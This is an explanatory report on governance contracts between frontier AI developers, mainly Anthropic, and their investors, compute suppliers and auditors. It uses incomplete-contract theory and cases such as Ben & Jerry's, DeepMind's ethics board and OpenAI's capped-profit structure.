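# Governance contracts between frontier AI developers and their investors, compute suppliers and auditors

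## Who negotiates with a frontier AI developer, and over what

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. The usual examples of developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The independent companies rent most of their computing power, raise most of their money from others, and need outsiders to vouch for their safety claims. These suppliers, investors and auditors often ask for more than money in return. A governance contract is an agreement that settles who may make which decisions at the developer, which safety terms bind it, or who may inspect it.

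Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed its contracts more fully than any other frontier AI developer, because it had to publish many of them before listing its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. The listing and a private share sale alongside it raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By then Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is more than eight times the amount raised.

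### What each party wants and can withhold

Founders want to raise capital without giving investors the control they usually get in return. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so they had a particular reason to care who would be in charge of their own company. Without special voting stock, their combined stake would have given them limited say once the company had public shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Founders can refuse to sell shares on terms they dislike. They can also leave and take staff with them, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI.

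Financial investors (venture capital firms, asset managers, sovereign wealth funds) want a return on their money and some protection for it. Their leverage is the next round of funding, and it shrinks as more investors compete to provide it. Spark Capital led a $450 million round for Anthropic in May 2023 and gained board representation through its partner Yasmin Razavi, according to Business Standard's *Who are the key investors backing AI startup Anthropic ahead of IPO?*. Later rounds reached $30 billion and $65 billion. Yet shortly before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, the class such investors usually buy, still elected only one of seven directors, and it was still Razavi. This comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous author who worked from the company's charter.

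Cloud and chip companies buy shares in a frontier AI developer or lend to it, and the developer spends much of its money on their machines. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. A supplier can withhold computing capacity. It can often withhold cash too, because it pays part of its investment in milestone tranches, which are due only when the developer meets a stated target. Amazon agreed to finance Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion tranches, each tied to an amount of computing capacity. Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $30 billion dependent on milestones, Fortune (2026) reported.

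These suppliers are also sales channels and rivals. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop competing models. Amazon also depends on Anthropic. It has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, and would have to find another use for it if Anthropic left.

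Evaluators and auditors want access and the freedom to publish what they find. Their jobs differ, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An evaluator tests a model's capabilities or behaviour, while an auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and gives an opinion. Suppose a developer claims its model will not help anyone make a pathogen. An evaluator would try to get that help out of the model. An auditor would check whether the safeguard against this was running in every version that customers used, who had the authority to switch it off, and whether the company's records match its account.

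An auditor therefore needs much more access than a login provides. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and systems that a company uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are partly arguing for their own line of work. They also know the present terms well, and they complain that developers grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An outside tester has little leverage beyond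 refusing to lend its reputation to the developer, which can choose another tester or, where no law requires a test, go without one.

State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so they can bargain with a developer that began as a nonprofit, as OpenAI did. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, they could object or ask for conditions in exchange for not objecting.

### Control rights and cash-flow rights

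A control right is the right to make a decision, such as electing directors or stopping a release. A cash-flow right is a claim on profits, revenue or sale proceeds. An ordinary share carries both in the same proportion, so it is easy to think of ownership as a single thing.

An investor might hold 20% of the economic rights in a developer and no votes. If someone buys the company for $50 billion, the investor collects $10 billion but has no vote on the sale. If the directors postpone a model for safety reasons and the company loses $5 billion in value, the investor bears $1 billion of the loss and cannot vote those directors out. Any influence has to come from something other than the shares, such as a veto in a separate agreement or the power to delay the next tranche of investment.

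Anthropic went public with roughly this arrangement. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file before it sells shares to the American public, it described five classes of stock:

- Class A, for the public, carries one vote per share and full economic rights.
- Class N, mainly for strategic business partners, carries the same economic rights and no votes except where the law requires them. It generally turns into Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer.
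- Class F is a single share for the founders' joint company, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the directors, and has no economic rights.
- Class E gives other employees votes on a few matters and no economic rights.

Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, relaying TechCrunch, put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, both in non-voting shares. According to the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders held about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them. That is roughly a tenth of the company, counting all the shares it may have to issue, but their one Class F share gives them more votes on general matters than all the Class A holders combined.

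Anthropic defends part of this split by arguing that trustees with no financial interest can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. But trustees who bear none of the loss from a bad decision may take less care over it, and the people who do bear the loss cannot remove them. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever given a guardian of the mission power over investors. One arrangement had failed, another had broken down once, and the third company, Anthropic, was preparing to go public. Three cases are too few to judge the design in general, but they suggest that investors without votes find other ways to press their case.

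Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits from it over the long term. This legal form gives directors room to turn down profit, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. But the law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest, so two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same release and both comply. This makes it important who chooses the directors and who has standing (the legal right to bring a claim before a court). Delaware law limits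 standing in such disputes to stockholders with a large enough holding.

### Where the terms are written

The parties spread their terms over several kinds of document. Some require a stockholder vote to change, while others require two signatures. Outsiders can read only some of the documents.

| Document | Typical contents | Who can change it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Share classes, votes, the public purpose | The board and a stockholder vote, plus any class with a veto | Yes |
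| Investors' rights agreement | Information rights, vetoes, registration of shares for sale | The company and the investors who signed, often by a set majority | Rarely, until a listing |
| Supply contract | Capacity, minimum payments, grounds for cancelling | Buyer and supplier | Seldom in full |
| Evaluation agreement | Access, timing, confidentiality, publication | Developer and evaluator | Rarely |
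| Memorandum with an attorney general | Conditions for not opposing a restructuring | The official and the company | Usually, once the official announces it |
| Voluntary policy | Tests, safeguards, conditions for release | The company alone | Yes, if the company publishes it |

The charter creates a company's share classes, so they do not need a separate document. They often start as part of a financing, although being in the charter can make them look more permanent than other terms. Anthropic, for example, created its Class T stock by amending its charter when it closed the 2023 funding round led by Spark.

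A public charter can also depend on a private document. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. As loops observed, the list of those matters was in an agreement that outsiders could not see, so they could not learn from the charter alone what the investors could block. The investors' rights agreement and the trust agreement were both still private on 7 October 2026. Anthropic published them on 26 October among the 33 exhibits to its filing, which Rijo (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

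Anthropic still redacted chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. Securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and judges not to be material. Readers can learn that Google's funding depends on a revenue target, but not how close Anthropic is to missing it. They would need to know this to judge how much pressure the target puts on a decision to delay a model.

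Supply terms can change within weeks. Between the filing of 26 October and an update on 10 November, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose by $2.3 billion in the same period.

### Contracts and voluntary policies

The voluntary policy in the last row of the table differs from the other entries because it has no counterparty. A contract binds at least two parties, none of whom can normally change it alone, and a breach gives the injured party a claim. In a voluntary policy, a company states what it intends to do, and it can later change the policy on its own. Critics, staff and customers can make a reversal embarrassing, but the policy alone does not give them a right to prevent it.

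In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interpreted Anthropic's position in late 2026 as a willingness to accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. Embedded evaluators are outside testers with continuing access inside the developer. The offer of access remains a policy as long as Anthropic can withdraw it alone. If Anthropic signs a fixed-term agreement that gives an evaluator access and the right to publish, withdrawing that access before the term ends becomes a breach of contract.

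KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A board can usually dissolve a committee that it set up itself. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require the boards of AI startups to have an AI safety committee, so that neither the company nor its investors could abolish it.

A developer can make a policy harder to abandon by promising another party that it will follow it. Whoever receives the promise can usually waive it, so the choice of party matters. A cloud company might give up a safety term in exchange for a larger order, and the people whom the term protected would have no say. The wording of the promise also matters. Many contracts contain a trigger, an event that shifts rights from one party to another, and a trigger is much more useful if it is verifiable, meaning that a party can prove to a court that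 it happened. Anthropic and the cloud provider Lambda each gained the right to cancel a $34.9 billion contract when a deadline for leasing a facility passed, and by 10 November neither had used that right. A judge could quickly settle a dispute over that date, but would find it far harder to settle one over the AGI clause in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI, under which rights changed once someone declared or verified artificial general intelligence.

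Even a provable term may not last, because the parties can agree to renegotiate the contract after signing it. They have most reason to do so when one regrets the bargain and the other wants something new. Anthropic cannot cancel its cloud commitment to Amazon unless Amazon commits a material breach, and both companies have a financial stake in that term. Safety terms, however, often protect people who are not parties to the contract. Which terms survive when they become a burden to one side?

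## What contract theory and older cases say about control (1986 to 2025)

Economists have studied that question since the 1980s, mostly with factories and start-ups in mind. They start from the incomplete contract, which does not say what to do in every situation. Any long-term contract with an AI developer is incomplete, because nobody who signed one in 2023 could have listed what a 2026 model would be able to do. Most of the theory is about who should decide when the contract does not cover a situation, and how people behave beforehand when they expect someone else to decide.

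### Residual control and hold-up

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into two types. Specific rights are those the contract lists. Residual rights are all the others, and they belong to whoever owns the asset. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

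The second run will probably happen, because both sides can gain from it and can bargain over the price. But owning the press gives the printer a larger share of the gain, which reduces what the publisher is willing to spend beforehand. Suppose the publisher could spend $6,000 on publicity that would make a second run worth $10,000. If the printer can bargain for half of the $10,000, the publisher would lose $1,000 on the publicity, so it doesn't buy any, and the two together miss out on $4,000. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses its partner's sunk investment to extract better terms.

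The publisher could protect itself by buying the press. But the printer, now an employee, would then have less reason to look after the press or find better ways to run it, because the publisher could take most of the benefit. Grossman and Hart therefore reject the idea that a merger always solves the problem. In their model, two firms first make investments that no contract can specify. Later they take decisions that they could not describe in advance but can bargain over without difficulty once they know the circumstances, so they always reach the best decision available at that point. The waste comes earlier, when they invest too little because they expect to do badly in the bargaining. One firm should buy the other only when gaining control improves its own management more than losing control harms the other's.

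Cloud companies and AI developers are each exposed to hold-up by the other. Anthropic could in principle threaten to leave Amazon's Rainier campus to seek a lower price, but its minimum spending commitment to Amazon removes most of that threat.

Grossman and Hart also point out that an owner cannot commit to intervening only when it would be useful, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance. A company that buys a firm with a social mission and promises to leave the mission alone faces the same difficulty. In a footnote, they concede that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. If an evaluation agreement lists tests for biological and cyber risks and a new kind of risk then appears, the developer, as the model's owner, can decide whether anyone may test for it.

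### Renegotiation and promises without a court

A contract can fail even when the parties know what has happened, because they may have been unable to describe events in enough detail for a court to verify later which of them occurred. Moore and Hart (1988) study this problem in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*. The parties can partly make up for it by agreeing in advance on a mechanism for revising the terms. But Moore and Hart conclude that the parties' ability to replace the contract with a new one severely limits what such a mechanism can do.

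A penalty is useful only if someone will still want to impose it after the breach. Suppose a developer promises its investor that it will delete any model it releases without testing. The developer skips the tests, and the model sells well. Deleting the model would now cost both of them money, so they agree to drop the clause. The developer could foresee this, so the clause never gave it a reason to test.

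Lecture notes from Wharton show that the same thing can happen to a right to audit. Suppose an entrepreneur owes an investor 100 and an audit costs 10. Under the contract, if the entrepreneur claims to have less than 100, the investor pays for an audit and collects what is there. An entrepreneur who has the full 100 can claim to have less and offer 90 to avoid the audit. The investor accepts, because an audit would bring in at most 90 after its cost. Entrepreneurs who expect this have no reason to report truthfully. A court would enforce the audit right if the investor asked, but the investor prefers to take the payment and waive it. This is an argument for giving audit rights over safety to someone who cannot accept a payment to waive them.

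A self-enforcing agreement is one that the parties keep without a court's help because they would lose future business by breaking it. Grossman and Hart point to Telser (1980) and Kreps (1984) for the role of reputation in enforcing long relationships. Suppose a company could gain 40 once by breaking a promise to a partner whose business is worth 8 a year. Ignoring interest, the company keeps the promise if it expects ten more years of that business, because it would lose 80 to gain 40. If it expects only four more years, it breaks the promise because it would lose only 32.

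These agreements suit promises that are too vague for a judge to enforce, because only the partner has to notice the breach. They are weakest when the relationship is about to end or the gain from breaking the promise suddenly grows. A developer also loses little by disappointing one investor if many others are competing to fund it. People whom a model might harm, but who buy nothing from the developer, cannot punish it by withdrawing their business.

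### Control that shifts with a signal

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, applied this theory to start-ups. An entrepreneur with no money needs a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, so they sometimes disagree about what the company should do. Aghion and Bolton asked whether a contract could make the two parties' objectives coincide and, where it could not, who should have control. One possible answer is contingent control, in which the contract gives control to one party or the other depending on a signal that a court can verify.

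In a simple example, an AI developer needs 85 to build a model, which earns 100 if released at once and 60 if delayed. The model has a 1/4 chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does harm of 70, which the developer counts against its earnings and the investor ignores. The developer's managers are also a little too cautious: they privately gain 20 from delaying a safe model, perhaps because they enjoy more time for research. Once the model exists, the developer and the investor can both see whether it is dangerous, but neither can prove it to a court without a test.

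| | Safe model (probability 3/4) | Dangerous model (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 in revenue | 100 in revenue − 70 in harm = 30 |
| Delay | 60 in revenue + 20 for managers = 80 | 60 in revenue |

The best policy is to release a safe model and delay a dangerous one.

If the investor has control, it always releases the model, because release earns 100 and delay earns 60. It expects to recover more than the 85 it invests, so it provides the money. But the expected harm is 1/4 × 70 = 17.5, so the venture yields 82.5 net of harm, 2.5 less than it cost. The developer would like to pay for a delay when the model is dangerous, since a delay would cost the investor 40 and prevent harm of 70, but it has no cash. Giving up its share of the revenue would not be enough, because a delayed model earns only 60 in total and the investor needs 85. A developer that counted all of the harm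 would do better not to start the venture, although it might go ahead if it expected a rival to build the same model anyway.

If the developer has control, it delays a dangerous model, as it should. Its managers would also like to delay a safe one, but here the investor has cash and can pay them to release it. They will want at least 20, which leaves the investor at most 80. The investor's expected return is therefore at most 3/4 × 80 + 1/4 × 60 = 75, which is less than the 85 it would have to put up, so it won't invest. Promising the managers at the start a bonus of 20 for a release would lead to the same figure. The developer would make the right decision every time, but it can't get the money to build the model.

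Suppose a perfect test for danger exists and both sides can prove its result in court. The contract gives the developer control if the test finds danger and gives the investor control otherwise. The investor releases every safe model and the developer delays every dangerous one, so the venture yields 3/4 × 100 + 1/4 × 60 = 90. All of this is revenue, so it can repay the investor's 85 and leave 5.

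If the contract only orders a delay when the test finds danger, somebody still has to decide how long to wait, which safeguards to add, whether a few customers can have access in the meantime, and when the problem is solved. The parties cannot describe all of this in advance, which is the reason to move control to someone who can decide later. They may still be able to describe a test, and that is all that is required to trigger the move.

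The result depends on how much the model costs. If it cost 70, the investor could accept developer control without a test. Between 75 and 90, only the contract with the test both gets funding and stops dangerous releases. Above 90, an investor would insist on control in every case. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) summarise Aghion and Bolton's general result similarly, saying that the entrepreneur keeps control of projects that can easily attract outside money, the investor takes control of those that cannot, and control of projects in between depends on events. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result on contingent control needs an additional condition, so it is less general than they had claimed.

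On this reasoning, higher training costs shift control towards investors unless expected revenue keeps up. It also suggests that Anthropic could raise tens of billions of dollars while its preferred investors elected one director in seven because those investors expected to make so much money that they were willing to give up control.

### Imperfect tests and who runs them

No test for dangerous capabilities is perfect. Suppose the test misses half of the dangerous models. The developer then delays 1/8 of all models, and the investor releases another 1/8 that are also dangerous. The venture now yields 3/4 × 100 + 1/8 × 60 + 1/8 × 30 = 86.25. This is still more than it yields under investor control and more than the 85 it costs, so even a mediocre test is worth having. But if the test missed more than two-thirds of the dangerous models, the venture would again be worth less than its cost.

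The worse test raises the investor's expected revenue from 90 to 95, because more models are released immediately and the investor does not bear the harm. If the test never found any danger, expected revenue would be 100. So an investor that chooses the test, pays the tester or sets the pass mark has a reason to want a weak test. If the investor fully controls the test, the contract is no different from investor control and yields 82.5.

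The developer has the opposite temptation, to raise false alarms. Once the investor has spent its 85, a false alarm about a safe model gives control to the managers, who can then hold up the investor by delaying the model, which gains them 20, or by demanding up to 40 to release it. An investor that expects constant false alarms again expects a return of at most 75 and will not fund the model. It can tolerate some false alarms. If the managers always settle for 20, the investor still gets its 85 back as long as the test wrongly flags no more than a third of safe models. A developer that wants outside money therefore serves its own interest by giving up control of the test before it signs.

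An outside tester helps only if neither side can pressure it, and experiments on auditors' pay suggest that who pays the tester matters a great deal. The contract's trigger must also be something a tester can establish, which was the difficulty with the AGI clause in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI.

The example assumes that the developer counts all of the harm, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the contract, and the developer's managers may own shares that gain from a release. Suppose the managers count only 30 of the 70. The test finds danger, so they get control, as the contract provides. But a release is worth an extra 40 to the investor, so it can offer the managers 35 to go ahead, and both sides are better off. The dangerous model then goes on sale without anyone breaching the contract. To prevent this, someone who cannot share in the payment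 would need a right to refuse the release.

### How venture capitalists use contingent control

Kaplan and Stromberg compared real contracts with the theory. They collected the terms of 213 investments, nearly all from the 1990s, that 14 American venture capital firms made in 119 companies. In 18% of the investments with information about the board, investors would gain control of it if the company did badly. Control of a majority of the votes could also switch in 18% of investments, and in 25% of first rounds. Almost 73% of the contracts had a contingent term, but this includes ordinary vesting, under which founders earn their shares by staying with the company. Excluding terms that depend on a founder staying, the proportion is about 53%.

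Most of the triggers were things a court could check. In one contract, the investors gained voting control if the company's earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed figure. In another, they gained a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Control could also move away from the investors. In 95% of the financing rounds, their special shares turned into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at a share price at least three times what they had paid.

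The investors' share of control roughly followed the pattern that Aghion and Bolton predicted. Investors were almost 30% more likely to have voting control throughout if the company had no revenue yet, and 20% less likely if its founders had already sold a company or taken one public. They also protected themselves against founders holding them up by threatening to leave. About 70% of the contracts barred founders from working for a competitor for a time, and about 41% made founders' shares vest.

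This is good evidence that investors and founders can write contracts that shift control in response to a signal, but much weaker evidence that such contracts would make AI safer. The venture contracts give investors control when the business does badly, whereas a safety trigger has to take control away from them, possibly when the business is doing very well and a delay would cost them most. The triggers were also overwhelmingly financial. Nearly all those that changed board control were failures to pay a dividend or buy back the investors' shares, and none measured non-financial performance. The closest term to a safety test vested some employees' shares when the Food and Drug Administration approved a new drug, so the parties could rely on the decision of a public agency that neither of them paid or controlled.

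The sample has limits. Kaplan and Stromberg already had a relationship with the 14 firms, and they had documents for only 59% of the companies' completed financing rounds. The median investment was $4.5 million, less than one ten-thousandth of Anthropic's $65 billion round. Most importantly, they studied the terms people signed and presumed that the parties could enforce them, but did not follow what happened when a company met a condition under which someone could lose control.

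### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen to a mission clause over 25 years. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, sold the company to the consumer-goods group Unilever in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The merger agreement kept an independent board at Ben & Jerry's to lead its social mission and protect the integrity of the brand, whoever owned the company. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the board received specific rights and Unilever bought the residual rights.

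For about two decades, neither side had much reason to test the agreement. Customers associated the brand with its politics, so interfering would probably have damaged the brand Unilever had bought. This changed in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called "Occupied Palestinian Territory". The mission was now a burden to Unilever, and some investors sued the company for not disclosing the boycott immediately, although a judge dismissed their case. After a long legal battle, the independent board settled with Unilever in December 2022, and the ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

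The settlement lasted until November 2024, when Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever in federal court in New York. They accused it of blocking public statements on Gaza, and later of suppressing planned criticism of President Trump. They also claimed that it still owed $4.5 million under the settlement, including $2 million meant for Palestinian almond growers. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that Unilever rejected the charge of censorship. Greenfield resigned from his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone.

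Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which it spun off in December 2025 while keeping a 19.9% stake. Around the same time, a new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, forced three directors off the Ben & Jerry's board, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026, six of the eight members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum argued that it had removed no one and that the directors had become ineligible, some through the term limit and others through alleged misconduct. The plaintiffs alleged a campaign to "censor, intimidate and purge" the board, in a complaint quoted in BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). In March, Mittal separately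 sued Unilever for defamation.

Funding was a second source of pressure. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depends on contributions from the company, said that Magnum had stopped funding it. In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the lawsuit. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its governance changes followed the merger agreement, according to Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

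On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed much of the case, including seven claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the agreement gave the board "primary" authority and instructed it to "safeguard" the brand, and that Unilever's reading would defeat both provisions. The judge held that the agreement's plain meaning did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over who joined or left the board. He did not need to decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The founders had negotiated a right to decide but not a sufficient right to enforce it in court, which mattered only once the owner stopped cooperating.

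The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over the missed payments, so a court may yet find that the term limit broke the agreement. But Magnum did not have to wait for that, and five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reported that Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave it the governance that the merger agreement required. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, described their backgrounds in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech, so they are not obvious opponents of the mission.

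Ben & Jerry's has also continued campaigning. In September 2026 a spokesperson listed recent positions on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, and pointed to a post criticising the Trump administration on postal voting, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). It is therefore hard to say how much of the mission has been lost. The evidence about control is stronger, because new eligibility rules removed all the independent members from the board within weeks, without anyone amending the board's authority over the mission. A safety board or a group of trustees at an AI developer would be vulnerable to the same tactic if the company or its investors could decide who was eligible to serve, or could cut off the body's funding.

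By late October the founders were exploring a deal to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. The independent board had five members again. But Magnum would have to approve any sale, and it told Reuters that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale (*Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*). Cohen said he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell.

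## The first safety terms at DeepMind and OpenAI (2014 to 2022)

Like the founders of Ben & Jerry's, the founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold to a much larger company that promised a separate board to protect their purpose. Hodson recounted in *DeepMind and Google* that one of them, Demis Hassabis, told a San Francisco conference in August 2010 that he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work as well as people can. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, and Hustad reported in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* that the deal included an AI ethics board.

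### Google's promises to DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board. He admitted that he was not privy to the details of the negotiations, according to the Oxford Martin School.

The content of DeepMind's safety terms is much less clear. Tallinn described a board that would oversee and consult DeepMind. According to an early press report quoted in the forum thread *has someone had a polite word with them*, the board was expected to write rules for how Google could use the technology. The account with the strongest terms appeared in 2019, in Hodson's article in the magazine 1843. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. The agreement prevented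 Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

Neither company has published the agreement, so the public cannot check whether the board could give advice, write rules or control the technology, which are very different powers. The claim that the agreement had solid legal backing comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. The board's membership was also secret, although all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be on it. If so, some of the people meant to restrain Google were also its employees. The board's greatest power would begin only once somebody decided that a program counted as AGI, and Google and DeepMind could easily have disagreed about that.

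Little is known of the safety board's work. One meeting was held at SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk runs. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then helped start a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him, according to a passage from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* quoted in a book review. Such an experience gives a company good reason to keep outsiders off its safety board, or at least to make them promise not to compete.

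Accounts of the sale often add that Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether such a limit covered surveillance as well as weapons, or whether Google could lift it alone. DeepMind did at some point adopt a commitment against supporting autonomous weapons, though it may not have come from the sale. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's campaign to hold the company to this commitment while the Pentagon was pressing AI suppliers to accept deals with no such restriction. The employee had no contract to enforce, and nearly all the senior people they asked for help declined.

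### Why a seller's leverage falls

Suppose one buyer bids 600 for a laboratory. A second buyer values the laboratory at 700, or at 650 if an independent board can restrict how the buyer uses the technology. The founders value such a board at 100, so they would rather take 520 with the board than 600 without it. The second buyer agrees because it gains 650 − 520 = 130, whereas it would gain less than 100 if it refused the board and outbid the first buyer.

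Once the sale closes, the founders can no longer take the rival's offer, and the buyer would gain 50 by ignoring the board. The founders can still threaten to resign, and if losing them would cost the buyer 80, the buyer keeps its promise. A few years later, the buyer may have other managers who can run the laboratory. Losing the founders would then cost only 20, so the buyer would gain by breaking its promise. This is a form of hold-up, in which the founders' sunk investment is the company they have already sold.

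Sellers can protect themselves by keeping something, such as a class of voting shares or the patents. The reported agreement on intellectual property may have been an attempt at this. But DeepMind's managers evidently thought they needed more, because they spent years negotiating with Google for greater independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

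Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Alphabet could do this without breaking a promise because it already owned the laboratory and would keep it if the talks failed. It also had a commercial reason to refuse, since a company that pays for years of research is reluctant to let others decide whether it can use the results. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

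### OpenAI's capped-profit partnership

OpenAI's founders considered a stricter control at the outset. In October 2015 Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive, emailed Musk to propose a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releases. This would have amounted to a veto, because management could not have released anything without the board. Altman and Musk would be the first members, and up to three others might join over the following year. *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026) describes the email, which became an exhibit when Musk sued OpenAI.

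OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares in its profits. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it created a partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a limit on its returns in advance, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not in the first round.

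An investor who put in $10 million in the first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion:

| What the stake would pay without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Below the cap, the investor has the same incentives as any other shareholder. If releasing a model early would raise the value of the stake from $200 million to $500 million, the investor would gain the full $300 million and so has a strong incentive to press for the release. The investor stops gaining from further success only above $1 billion.

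The cap also changes who gains from a gamble. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a safe course, which makes an investor's stake worth $1 billion, and a risky one with an equal chance of making it worth $4 billion or nothing. An uncapped investor would expect $2 billion from the gamble and might well prefer it. An investor capped at $1 billion would expect only $500 million and prefer the safe course. The nonprofit, which receives everything above the cap, would expect $1.5 billion from the gamble and get nothing from the safe course. A nonprofit board concerned only with its future budget would therefore take more risk than its capped investors wanted. Under the cap, the largest rewards would go to the nonprofit, and its directors were responsible for putting safety ahead of money.

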